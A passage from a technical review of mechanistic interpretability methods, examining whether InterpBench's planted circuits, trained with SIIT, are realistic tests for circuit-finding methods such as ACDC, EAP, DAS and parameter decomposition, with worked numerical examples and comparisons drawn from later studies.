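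Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, reran all five methods on 15 InterpBench models and one new SIIT model. Using every possible score threshold, they found median AUROCs of 0.979 for ACDC, 0.975 for EAP with integrated gradients and 0.960 for plain EAP. The two kinds of subnetwork probing scored about 0.85. The order at the top changed when they calculated AUROC from circuits of ten fixed sizes instead. EAP with integrated gradients came first, and ACDC fell behind two graph-learning methods that they had developed or adapted.

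A method can have an AUROC this high without recovering the circuit. Consider a network with 262 connections, of which 15 are in the circuit. With an AUROC of 0.975, a true connection has on average about six of the 247 false ones ranked above it, so many of the 15 top-ranked connections can be false. When Tan and colleagues allowed each method to report no more connections than the true circuit contained, ACDC and both versions of EAP had a median recall of between 0.56 and 0.59, so by this measure even the best methods have trouble with the minimum test.

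### Whether failure here predicts failure on large models

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their models are very small, that each performs only one algorithm, and that results on them may not carry over to larger models. They still describe InterpBench as a "worst-case analysis", arguing that a method that can't recover accurate circuits in these models won't give faithful results on state-of-the-art language models. The phrase may confuse readers, because they treat planted circuits as the easy case.

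The argument works only if planted circuits are at least as easy as natural ones in every respect that affects the method. In several respects they clearly are. The agent-explanation benchmark labels only 163 components across 84 circuits, or about two per circuit, and no other tasks use the same parts of the network. The strictness loss also discourages duplicates. Methods that score each connection separately can miss duplicates because removing only one copy may change nothing.

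A rerun by Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, also suggests that planted circuits are fairly easy to recover. They used the 16 main models and the name-completion model, and counted how many connections had to change to turn each reported circuit into the true one. Circuits from EAP with integrated gradients needed 2.98 changes on average. Circuits from their own method needed 3.16, although it only fits a sparse linear regression to activations from ordinary runs, without swaps or gradients. This purely correlational method may do so well because planted networks contain few misleading correlations.

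The gradients may be an exception. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their SIIT models were very small. They suggest this could explain why subnetwork probing and plain EAP did worse than ACDC, which uses actual interventions. The gradients may be small because they trained the models to 100% on both interchange measures.

Such training could shrink gradients. On classification tasks, Gupta and colleagues measured error for EAP with cross-entropy, whose slope with respect to the raw score of the correct answer is the probability of that answer minus 1. A network that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.999 therefore has a slope of only −0.001. A language model predicting ordinary text is usually much less certain, because many continuations are plausible. A gradient-based method could therefore fail on SIIT models for a reason that is largely absent from large models,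 and in that case the worst-case argument wouldn't apply.

Small gradients alone can't explain EAP's low AUROC, though. AUROC depends only on how the connections are ranked, and dividing every gradient by 1,000 leaves the ranking unchanged. The gradients must also rank the connections wrongly. Suppose the error is L = u², and a swap changes u from 0 to 1. The error rises by 1, but the slope at u = 0 is zero, so EAP gives the connection a score of zero. Integrated gradients averages the slope, 2u, over evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, which gives the correct value of 1. This would explain why it did well on the same models. The size of the gradients does matter in subnetwork probing, because the method balances them against a penalty for keeping parts. But Gupta and colleagues varied the strength of that penalty, which should have reduced the problem.

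The later reruns make EAP's failure look less severe. Tan and colleagues found a median AUROC of 0.960, and Yin and colleagues report an average of 3.61 corrections for plain EAP, not far above the 2.98 for the version with integrated gradients. Yin and colleagues used the same main models, so the gradients should have been equally small. However, they counted errors in one final circuit instead of evaluating a whole ranking, while Tan and colleagues used validation tasks to choose between raw and absolute scores for each method, which may have helped EAP. It is unclear how much the small gradients contributed to the original result, and that result is a poor reason to reject EAP for large models.

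The answer key can also make a method look worse than it is. In the rerun by Yin and colleagues, missed connections accounted for 75% of the errors made by EAP with integrated gradients and 72% of those made by plain EAP. Some of these may be real failures, but SIIT doesn't test connections one at a time, so the trained network may not use every connection in the key. A method that leaves out a component with no effect, like the one in the input-copying task, loses points even though it describes the network's behaviour correctly.

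Zero ablation could lead to the opposite error, in which a method that relies on it is penalized for reporting a component outside the planted circuit, even though zeroing that component changes the model's answers. In the bracket-comparison model, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed 75% of the answers. Gupta and colleagues concede that results like this may mean that the planted circuits are "not entirely true", although they add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

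A failure on InterpBench therefore supports a prediction about large models only if someone has identified the cause of the failure and shown that it is also present in large models.

### What success would show

Gupta and colleagues don't claim that a method which succeeds on planted circuits will also succeed on large models, and the worst-case argument doesn't imply it. A method might pass because it is good at finding variables held in whole heads, then fail when several heads share a variable. Using the InterpBench ranking to choose a method for a large model means assuming that the two kinds of network are similar in the relevant ways, and the realism test gives only limited support for that.

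More planted models of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help. Tan and colleagues started with 84 InterpBench models. They excluded one because the released model was defective, and 48 because their circuits duplicated those of eight others at the level of detail used for scoring. An average over the full collection therefore counts a few circuits many times.

Larger and more varied planted models are hard to produce. In a later retrospective on the web page for Gupta and colleagues' benchmark, first author Rohan Gupta says the work was "not really" useful, mainly because "Things don't scale." He explains that training took far too long to get working even on Tracr programs, and that a more realistic version would need superposition deliberately added between components. He adds that the number of interventions would grow exponentially without a cleverer way of choosing them.

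Tan and colleagues had similar trouble when they tried to plant circuits for 30 more programs. One program didn't compile within the time limit, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs. Different training settings might have fixed some of these failures. But a benchmark can include only the networks in which planting worked, so it may over-represent algorithms that are easy to fit into assigned components.

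## The view that the supervision creates the localization

Critics of planted circuits argue that researchers can either train a network realistically without knowing its algorithm, or force a known algorithm into it and be left unsure whether the training method or the algorithm is realistic. SIIT does the second, and critics suspect that each variable ends up in a single component only because the loss required it.

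A critic who holds this view can still value networks with known mechanisms highly and support building more of them. The critic can also refuse to treat an InterpBench score like a score on a mathematics or coding test, because someone who tunes a method until its InterpBench score rises may only have adapted it to the peculiarities of networks trained with SIIT.

InterpBench gives this view some support, because components outside the circuit stayed out of the computation only when Gupta and colleagues penalized their influence. The x-counting model had the highest weight on this penalty, a strictness weight of 10, but components outside its circuit still had the largest effect of any model's. The other numerical task, comparing brackets, had a weight of only 0.4 and no outside effect above 0.00, so numerical tasks aren't always hard to confine to the assigned components.

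### What the losses forbid

A small example shows which arrangements the training losses rule out. Suppose heads A and B add their outputs to produce a number v, and the alignment map assigns v to A. The base input has v = 1 and the source input has v = 5. Swapping in A's output from the source input should therefore change the result to 5, while swapping in B's should leave it at 1.

There are at least four ways to build this network. A can write v while B writes nothing. Each head can write v/2. A can write v − 2 while B always writes 2. A can write v together with a fixed marker in another direction, while B, in a later layer, writes v only if the marker is absent.

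| Arrangement | A and B on the base input | Swap A (target 5) | Swap B (target 1) | Zero A | Zero B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carries v | 1 and 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each carries v/2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A carries v − 2, B carries 2 | −1 and 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| A carries v, B is a backup | 1 and 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four networks output 1 on the base input and 5 on the source input, so each has an ordinary task loss of zero. With squared error, the split network has an IIT loss of (3 − 5)² = 4 and a strictness loss of (3 − 1)² = 4. Both losses are zero for the other three networks. The objective therefore rules out splitting, but not constant contributions or dormant backups.

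The same calculation works for any split. If A carries αv and B carries (1 − α)v, swapping A gives 1 + 4α and swapping B gives 5 − 4α. The IIT loss and the strictness loss both equal

16(1 − α)²,

which is zero only when α = 1. The task loss is zero for every α. As far as the task is concerned, the one-head network is a single point on a line of equally good solutions, and the intervention losses push training towards that point.

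Ordinary training may also favour some ways of splitting a computation between heads, but it is hard to predict which. For example, the effect of weight decay, a common penalty on the squares of the weights, depends on how the heads are built. Suppose two heads contribute shares α and 1 − α of the output. If each head had a single weight, the penalty would be α² + (1 − α)², which is smallest for an even split. But a head's output passes through two trained matrices, and the smallest sum of squares for two weights whose product is α is 2α. The total for both heads is then 2α + 2(1 − α) = 2, whatever the split. Each head in use also needs weights to direct its attention, which favours using one head. Researchers have to look at trained networks to find out which split ordinary training produces.

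The objective is also more lenient on classification tasks, which make up 14 of the 16 main InterpBench tasks. Suppose v is either +1 or −1, A carries 0.9v, B carries 0.1v, and the network answers according to the sign of their total. With +1 as the base and −1 as the source, swapping A gives a total of −0.8, which changes the answer as intended, and swapping B gives a total of 0.8, which doesn't change it. Both interchange measures are at 100%, even though B carries a tenth of the variable. The losses are still above zero, and further training would shrink B's share, but Gupta and colleagues stopped training once both measures reached 100%.

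### Evidence from zero ablation

In the third network in the table, replacing B's output with its mean changes nothing, because both are 2, but zeroing B changes the answer from 1 to −1. Gupta and colleagues found this pattern in some of their models. Mean-ablating a component outside the circuit never changed more than 9% of the answers in any of the 16 main models. Zeroing outside components had an effect in eight of them. The largest effect was between 1% and 11% of answers in six of these models and 43% in the x-counting model, while in the bracket-comparison model zeroing one outside component changed every answer.

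The constant arrangement shows that Gupta and colleagues' two readings, that the circuits are untrue and that zero ablation is unreliable, are compatible. Head B doesn't help distinguish one input from another, but the network still needs it. B therefore belongs in the circuit if a circuit is defined as everything the network needs to produce the right answer, but not if a circuit is defined as where v is.

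Gupta and colleagues looked at the size of the activations. Most of the outside components that mattered under zero ablation had activations with very low variance, as we would expect if their contributions were constant. Among the exceptions, they single out the last MLP layer of a model that counts words by length. Zeroing it changed 11% of the answers, and they say its role isn't well understood.

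Constant outputs from the outside components can't explain all the results. Accuracy was lower when Gupta and colleagues mean-ablated all these components together. Replacing constants with their means changes nothing, however many are replaced, so some of the components' outputs must vary between inputs.

The spam-detection model gave the opposite result. Swapping a component in its circuit always changed the answer, but zeroing one never did. A dormant backup would produce this pattern, as in the last row of the table. A minority share outside the circuit would too, because zeroing a head that carries 0.9v leaves 0.1v, which still has the right sign. That share could come from the token embeddings (the vectors that first represent each token) rather than a head or an MLP layer, since embeddings go directly into the residual stream and neither loss involves swapping them. Mean ablation of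 the same circuit components changed 22% of the answers, perhaps because the mean leaned towards the more common answer and outweighed the small share. These measurements can't distinguish a backup from a minority share, but either would mean that information about spam also exists outside the planted circuit.

### Whether redundant heads can escape

Anders and Garriga-Alonso worried that redundant heads might be another way around the strictness loss. Suppose that an assigned head, A, and two unassigned heads, B and C, all do the same job, and a later MLP layer takes the median of their values. On the base input, all three values are 1. Swapping B changes them to 1, 5 and 1, which leaves the median at 1, so the strictness loss is zero. Swapping A changes them to 5, 1 and 1, and the median is still 1, but the algorithm outputs 5. The IIT loss is therefore (1 − 5)² = 16, so the original objective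 already penalizes this network.

The loophole exists only if B and C copy their values from A, as in the earlier 3x + 2 example, because swapping the value at A then changes all three. Heads in the same layer can't receive each other's output, so B and C would have to be in later layers than A.

If the three heads compute v independently, swapping B and C together adds nothing to the test. It produces 1, 5 and 5, the same combination as starting from the source input and swapping in A's value from the base input. The IIT loss already requires the answer 1 in that case. With more unassigned components, swapping random subsets of them does extend the test. For example, with three unassigned heads, swapping two gives 1, 5, 5 and 1, which no single swap can produce.

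Neither version of the strictness loss penalizes the dormant backup, because it writes nothing on any task input and swapping its output has no effect. But the backup doesn't reduce any of the three losses either, so training doesn't favor forming one. Planted models may therefore lack the backup heads that researchers have found in language models, even though the objective permits them.

### Heads, neurons and subspaces

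Assigning a variable to a component requires that the chosen component carry it and that no other component share it. The first requirement is often harmless, since the heads in a layer are interchangeable before training. How much the second restricts the network depends on the kind of component that receives the variable.

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) distinguishes between representations with and without a privileged basis. A basis is privileged if something in the architecture treats the individual coordinates as special. The residual stream mostly lacks one, because components write to it by addition and read from it through matrices. If we multiply everything written to the stream by an invertible matrix, and everything read from it by the inverse, the values in the stream change but the model's outputs don't.

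In the earlier example with the direction (0.6, 0.8), s = 3 appeared as (1.8, 2.4). The rotation

(a, b) → (0.6a + 0.8b, −0.8a + 0.6b)

turns this into (3, 0), which puts s entirely in the first coordinate. For almost any network that stores s along some direction of its own, there is an equivalent one that stores it in the chosen coordinate. (The equivalence isn't always exact, since some transformers subtract the mean of the coordinates before each block, which singles out one direction.) Forcing s into a chosen subspace of the stream is therefore mostly a matter of labelling.

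Rotation preserves angles, so it can't separate features in superposition. Three features at 120 degrees to each other in two dimensions stay at 120 degrees. Giving each a private subspace would take a third dimension. Reserving space can use up much of a model's representation. The letter slots that Huang and colleagues trained into T5-small took up half of each token's vector.

The neurons in an MLP layer do have a privileged basis. If the layer's nonlinear function replaces negative numbers with zero, inputs of (3, −4) to two neurons give an output of (3, 0). If we first apply the rotation above, the inputs become (−1.4, −4.8) and the output is (0, 0), which no rotation can turn back into (3, 0). We can reorder the neurons without changing what the layer computes, but moving a variable from a direction spread across many neurons to a single neuron generally requires a different computation.

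The architecture also fixes the boundaries between heads. A head applies the same matrix to every position, and its attention weights are never negative. It can therefore add x and y by attending to both positions equally and doubling the result, but it can't subtract y from x in the same way unless the vectors mark which number is which. Two heads can compute x − y, with one adding x and the other subtracting y. Assigning x − y to a single head forces the network to find another method.

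Most InterpBench models assign variables to heads and MLP layers, so the objection is stronger for them than it would be for models that assign variables to subspaces of the residual stream. Ordinary training seems to produce compact subspaces without such supervision. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measured this in five models by swapping the residual stream between inputs from different groups. A version of DAS located the information responsible for the differences between groups in 12 to 32 dimensions, or 0.6% to 6.3% of the stream's width, and the percentage was smaller in larger models. DAS searches for small subspaces, so this doesn't rule out that the models use others too, but it does suggest that training a variable into a compact subspace is realistic.

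### A precedent from 2022

Elhage and colleagues also tried to make features line up with single neurons. They changed the nonlinear function in the MLP layers to the softmax linear unit (SoLU):

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1, with most of the weight on the largest numbers. Multiplying each input by its weight leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This weakens a feature spread over many neurons much more than one concentrated in a single neuron.

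With this change alone, a model performed about as well as an ordinary one 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more performance. Elhage and colleagues restored the performance by adding a normalization step after the function. In blinded tests of the resulting models, people could quickly find a clear explanation for 60% of neurons, compared with 35% in ordinary models, although the gain was smaller in the largest models.

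The normalization step also rescales weak patterns, so it can undo the suppression of spread-out features. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After normalization, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The check was informal and he wasn't blinded, but the result matched what the researchers expected if spread-out features survived as small activations. They warned that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could miss these features and wrongly conclude that they understood everything in the layer.

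With SoLU, as with planted circuits, training pressure produced tidy structure where the researchers were looking and may have moved other computation elsewhere. SIIT's strictness loss is a safeguard that SoLU lacked, but it can still miss constant contributions, information in the embeddings and small shares of a variable.

### Later attempts to concentrate computation

Researchers have since found several ways to impose concentration, which differ in whether the experimenters choose the location. *Gradient Routing* (2024) masks the training signal so that chosen data update only chosen regions of a network. The experimenters choose the location, as they do with IIT. Other methods require only that the computation be compact, and its location results from training, so researchers can study the effect of concentration alone.

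In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers at OpenAI trained models by setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. The circuits for simple Python tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted text equally well. One circuit, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, had 12 nodes and 9 connections.

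The pressure to concentrate changed the structure of these models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) also found that a substantial fraction of the remaining individual weights in such models had an understandable role on their own, which was not true of dense models. Some redundancy survived, however, and the OpenAI researchers had to merge a few apparently redundant components by hand to get a minimal circuit for counting nested brackets.

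At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser made predictions worse, and the researchers called the sparse models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy". Barez and colleagues report that weight-sparse training still takes substantially more computation than ordinary training, and that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. The inefficiency of sparse models gives critics only weak evidence that dense models benefit from spreading computation out, because removing 999 of every 1,000 weights reduces a network's capacity however it organizes its computation.

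A more direct test is to take a naturally trained model and concentrate one behaviour in it. Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proposed something like this, asking whether fine-tuning could make GPT-2 small do nearly all of its name completion within the published circuit. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) concentrated four behaviours, including name completion, in eight language models with up to 4 billion parameters. His method ranks the connections by importance, cuts the weakest, and trains a small set of added weights so that the remaining connections reproduce the original model's output. It keeps each cut only if task accuracy and general text prediction stay within set limits.

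In 30 of 32 cases, the resulting circuits were smaller than those EAP with integrated gradients found in the unchanged models, and they were 8.1 times smaller on average. The same search without weight updates gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32 cases, so training created most of the compactness. Training the added weights without cutting connections left the importance scores as widely spread as before.

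Senthil Kumar also tested how well GPT-2 small matched the published algorithm for name completion. He swapped the variable that the algorithm assigns to one group of heads and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. It did for 64.5% of input pairs in the original model and 93.0% in the condensed circuit. The network trained to be compact therefore fitted the simple account much better than the natural network did, which is close to what critics suspect of planted models. The condensed circuit also left out three of the eight backup heads in the published circuit.

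General text prediction became somewhat worse. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by a median of 9% on a dataset the method hadn't used. Any narrow fine-tuning may cause some of this. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same behaviours raised perplexity by 37% on a different set of text and shrank the circuits to only about half their previous size.

### When forcing a location does no harm

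Defenders of planted circuits can reply that it doesn't matter whether supervision forced an arrangement if ordinary training often produces the same one. In the early IIT work, for example, ordinary training had already produced most of the intended arrangement in the image network, as measured on its training inputs.

Condensation supports the reply too. When Senthil Kumar searched the original models for circuits, those circuits contained a median of 100% of the connections in the condensed ones, compared with 8% for random sets of the same size. So training mainly concentrated each behaviour into connections that already mattered. When he instead picked the connections at random and trained the added weights to use them, accuracy didn't come close to the condensed circuit's in any of the 32 cases. SIIT avoids this problem by starting from random weights, before the network has come to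 rely on particular locations.

Sparse and dense models can also share an algorithm. The bracket-counting circuit in the OpenAI model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that long lists would dilute this average and make the model close nested lists incorrectly. Long lists caused this error in the sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. The dense models had apparently learned something with the same weakness, although their circuits were much larger.

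These results support using planted circuits as models of which steps a network performs, but give less support for using them as models of how many components share each step. The condensed circuits ranged from 3 to 1,976 connections. The average reduction was about 18-fold for name completion and for repeating earlier sequences, but 5.1-fold for subject–verb agreement and 2.7-fold for completing Python documentation. Some behaviours are evidently much easier to concentrate than others, whereas the InterpBench models built from programs give every variable a single component regardless of the task.

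## The view that heads and neurons are the wrong units

Supporters and critics of planted circuits have mostly argued about how many heads and MLP layers share each step of a computation. Some researchers think heads and layers are the wrong units to count. A computation that involves five heads may be a single compact object when described in other units, just as a variable that involves two neurons may lie along one direction. If so, SIIT ties variables to the wrong parts, and circuit-finding methods search among those same parts. A natural model could then be well organized and still look distributed when a method scores heads one at a time.

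Researchers have looked for better units in activations and in weights. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions in activation space, while parameter decomposition splits weight matrices into simple pieces that can span several heads. Both methods allow far more candidate units than there are heads. The main objection is that such a flexible search can find tidy structure almost anywhere.

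### Learning a direction that carries a variable

Suppose one neuron in the adding network holds x, another holds y, and a later layer adds both to z. The two neurons' values sum to s = x + y, but neither neuron holds s alone. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the neurons hold 1 and 2. On the source input (7, 3, 6), they hold 7 and 3, so s is 10. Swapping the source value of s into the high-level model's base run gives 10 + 3 = 13. In the network, swapping only the first neuron gives 7 + 2 + 3 = 12, and swapping only the second gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7.

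To use DAS, a researcher chooses a place in the network and the number of coordinates, k, that the variable may occupy. DAS starts with a random rotation matrix Q and runs the network on both inputs. It rotates each activation vector h to get new coordinates z = Qh, replaces k of the base's coordinates with the source's, and rotates the result back:

h_new = Qᵀ[(I − D)Qh_base + DQh_source].

Here I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each swapped coordinate and 0 everywhere else. The network completes its run from h_new, and the loss compares its output with the high-level model's. Training changes only Q. The final score is the accuracy of the swaps on new pairs of inputs.

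With k = 1, the rotation that works here is

(a, b) → ((a + b)/√2, (b − a)/√2).

The base becomes about (2.12, 0.71) and the source (7.07, −2.83). Swapping the first coordinate gives (7.07, 0.71), which rotates back to (4.5, 5.5). These add up to 10, so the network outputs 13. Swapping both neurons would also give 13, but it would transfer the difference between x and y as well. If another part of the network used that difference to compute which number was larger, its result would change too.

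*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced DAS, which replaced a brute-force search over alignments with this gradient-based search. The coordinates that DAS doesn't swap can hold other variables. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) also reserves some of them for activity that has no effect on behaviour. Researchers still have to choose k. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) trains a separate rotation for each candidate value and keeps the best, while *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns k during training, using a mask with values between 0 and 1.

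### Directions compared with raw coordinates

*MIB* compares several choices of unit in language models trained without supervision of their internal parts. One of its high-level models adds two-digit numbers and has a variable for carrying the one. With 17 + 25 as the base, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. If the source is 30 + 47, the carry is 0, so swapping it into the base should change the answer to 32. Other variables record the correct option in a four-choice question, or the continent a city is on.

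For most tasks, the researchers made these swaps in the residual stream. DAS learned new directions for each variable. Another method learned a mask to select which of the stream's raw coordinates to swap. A third applied the same kind of mask to features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that describes each activation vector using a few features from a large dictionary. The simplest method swapped the whole vector. The table gives the percentage of swaps on which Llama 3.1 agreed with the high-level model, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

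| Variable | DAS | Raw coordinates | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, colour questions | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Position of the answer, science questions | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Carry in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

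DAS had the best average for every variable in the table. SAE features, which researchers developed to be better units than raw coordinates, did worse than raw coordinates in all five rows. In some other comparisons, raw coordinates beat DAS at the best layer. For example, raw coordinates scored 99% and DAS scored 94% for the answer to the science questions in Gemma 2.

DAS has an advantage in this comparison because it fits its directions to the high-level model, whereas the masks can only select from a fixed list. *MIB* calls the result unsurprising and treats DAS's score as a target for methods that find features without such supervision. The raw coordinates are also dimensions of the residual stream, which mostly lacks a privileged basis, rather than MLP neurons. The results therefore support using directions in the stream, but they don't show that neurons inside MLP layers are poor units.

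*MIB* tests heads more directly with name completion in GPT-2 small. Four heads carry information about the repeated name, and the high-level model has one variable for its position and another for its identity. When the researchers could assign only whole heads, the best arrangement gave position to three heads and identity to the fourth. The mean squared error in predicting the model's preference between the names was 2.45 for position and 2.82 for identity. DAS reduced these errors to 2.20 and 2.08 by using directions within the heads. Finer units helped, especially for identity, but whole heads were a usable approximation.

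### Splitting the weights into pieces

DAS can only look for a variable that someone has already thought of. Parameter decomposition starts without a high-level model and tries to divide the network's weights into parts that do separate jobs.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced a version called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). They trained an ordinary language model with four layers, six heads per layer and 67 million parameters, then decomposed all 24 of its weight matrices apart from those that convert tokens to vectors and back. VPD writes each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

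W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the dot product of the incoming activation with v and multiplies u by the result. If v = (1, 1) and u = (2, 0), an input of (1, 2) gives 3 × (2, 0) = (6, 0). A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which lets VPD separate computations on features in superposition. A remainder term holds whatever the pieces miss, and a penalty keeps it small.

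There are endless ways to write a matrix as such a sum, so the training losses have to choose among them. A second network estimates the importance, g, of each piece at each token. A piece with g = 1 must stay, and one with g = 0 should be removable without changing the model's output. The minimality loss adds up

|g|ᵖ, with p > 0,

over all pieces and tokens, so training pushes as many importances as possible towards zero. Another loss penalizes pieces that matter on many inputs, because unrelated computations can otherwise end up in the same piece.

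VPD then tests the importances by ablation. It multiplies each piece by a number between its importance g and 1, runs the altered model, and measures how far the output differs from the original. A piece with g = 1 stays as it is, while one with g = 0 can be deleted, weakened or left in place. VPD chooses some of these multipliers at random and uses gradient ascent to search for the combination that changes the output most.

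This adversarial ablation is stricter than deleting all the unimportant pieces together. Suppose piece A adds 5 to an output and piece B subtracts 5. Deleting both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that only deleted them together would count both as unimportant. The adversary can delete just one and shift the output by 5, so VPD has to count both as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD 38,912 pieces. It used about 10,000 of them, with an average of 205 active at each token. Keeping only pieces with an importance above zero raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The pieces therefore reproduce much of the model's behaviour, but the drop in quality is large for a language model.

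### Attention pieces that span several heads

The attention heads in a layer occupy separate blocks of the same weight matrices, and a piece can lie within one block or span several. In the model's second layer (layer 1, counting from zero), Bushnaq and colleagues found that none of the pieces they examined for attention scores was confined to a single head.

The most detailed example is attention to the previous token. In layer 1, head 1 puts about 60% of its attention there. Researchers would usually call it a previous-token head and assign the behaviour to it, even though other heads in the layer also attend to the previous token.

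An attention score depends on a query from the current token and a key from an earlier one. Bushnaq and colleagues traced much of the attention to recent tokens to one query piece and one key piece. These were important at 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. Both had their largest weights in head 1 and substantial weights in other heads. The pair's contribution to the attention score in head h, at a distance of τ tokens, is

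(query activation) × (u_Q^h · R_τ u_K^h) × (key activation),

where u_Q^h and u_K^h are the parts of the two write vectors that belong to head h, and R_τ is the rotation that the model uses to encode distance. The two activations are the same for every head, but the middle factor isn't. If the activations are 2 and 3, a middle factor of 0.5 adds 3 to the score in one head, and a factor of 0.2 adds 1.2 in another. For this pair, the middle factor was strongest at short distances and weak or negative further back, in head 1 and in other heads.

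Bushnaq and colleagues then ablated the query pieces one at a time. Removing the previous-token piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect on average attention. On individual prompts, subtracting only the contribution of the query–key pair also eliminated attention to recent tokens across the heads.

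The heads don't seem to be redundant copies of each other. All except head 4 contributed at least somewhat to this behaviour, but the parts of the residual stream they read from overlapped about as much as random ones would, or slightly less. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the heads collect different information. That would help the model, since one head can pass on at most 128 dimensions of a 768-dimensional stream. If SIIT forced all copying from the previous token into head 1, the layer could copy much less.

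The same query piece also works with a key piece that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Nearly every head uses this second pair, some to attend a few tokens back and head 4 to attend much further back. Other pieces are concentrated in fewer heads. For example, one that helps detect phrases like "there is" and "it seems" has almost all its weight in two heads.

These results are good evidence that assigning a behaviour to the head that shows it most clearly can leave out much of the computation, but weaker evidence that the computation is a single unit. VPD's pieces span all the heads in a layer by default, and none of its losses penalizes this, so we should expect a piece to have some weight in every head. Bushnaq and colleagues treat the weights as indirect evidence and rely on the ablations.

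The ablations are also consistent with another description. The query piece is active at almost every token, so it may mainly supply a nearly constant signal, which each head turns into its own preference for recent tokens. There would then be five similar computations with a shared input, and removing that input would stop all of them. VPD represents the shared input as one piece, while a researcher counting heads would find five computations.

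### Successful swaps where nothing was computed

The two-neuron example also shows a weakness of DAS. The neurons held x and y, and the network hadn't yet added them, but DAS found a direction that behaved exactly like their sum. It succeeded because a later layer used only the sum.

If a third neuron holds z and the network adds all three numbers in one step, DAS can find equally good directions for x + y, y + z and x + z. Each direction fits a different algorithm, although the network never computes any of these sums as an intermediate step. A perfect score shows that later layers respond to the chosen combination of activations, but not whether an earlier layer computed it.

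The experiments that introduced DAS included a case like this. DAS found perfect alignments for whether two things are equal and for whether one word entails another. The representation of entailment broke down into representations of the individual words, but the representation of equality did not break down this way. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* therefore recommends studying what a direction is made up of after finding it.

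A direction can pass every swap even when the activations along it play no part in the network's ordinary answers. Suppose a network computes and outputs a number v without using neurons a and b in the layer under study. Neuron a also holds v, but no later layer uses it. Neuron b is zero on every ordinary input, but a later layer would add 2b to the output if b were active. The values of (a, b) are (1, 0) on a base input with v = 1 and (5, 0) on a source input with v = 5.

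Swapping either neuron, or both, leaves the output at 1. Swapping the direction halfway between them, (1, 1)/√2, moves the base from (1, 0) to (3, 2), and the output becomes 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The same thing happens for every pair of inputs, because the swap changes b by half the change in v and the later layer doubles it. DAS could learn this direction and give it a perfect score. But the swap works by using the value in a neuron that has no effect on the output to activate one that is normally inactive.

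*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about this problem. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned of an "interpretability illusion", in which swapping a subspace activates a dormant pathway and misrepresents how the model works. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that explanations from DAS are still useful because they can predict and control the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues think the underlying disagreement is about what an explanation is for.

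The reply is reasonable if the aim is to control a model. It doesn't help much to locate where natural models carry out their computations, because the direction in the example controls the output perfectly but gives the wrong location. The error is most serious for a single head or MLP layer, since the residual stream can carry the real variable past it. If the swap is in a residual stream that all the relevant information passes through, DAS may find the wrong direction but still correctly show that the variable is present in that layer.

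### Alignment maps without restrictions

DAS uses rotations, so each coordinate it swaps is a weighted sum of activations, but the definition of a successful interchange intervention does not require the alignment map to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under assumptions they regard as reasonable, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the alignment map can be any function.

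This could happen if every input produces a different activation vector at the chosen layer, the network answers ordinary inputs correctly, and later layers can produce any required answer from some vector. A sufficiently complicated map can then work as a lookup table. To swap s in the adding network, it identifies the base as (1, 2, 3) and the source as (4, 5, 6), computes the required answer, 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and inserts a vector that later layers turn into 12. Because the map does the addition, it would pass the same test if the network used a different algorithm, or if the researcher had asked about y + z.

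Sutter and colleagues conclude that we can learn nothing about a network's algorithm from interchange interventions unless we also assume something about how the network encodes information. Most researchers assume the encoding is linear. Without that assumption, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex the map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables may be for the sake of better accuracy.

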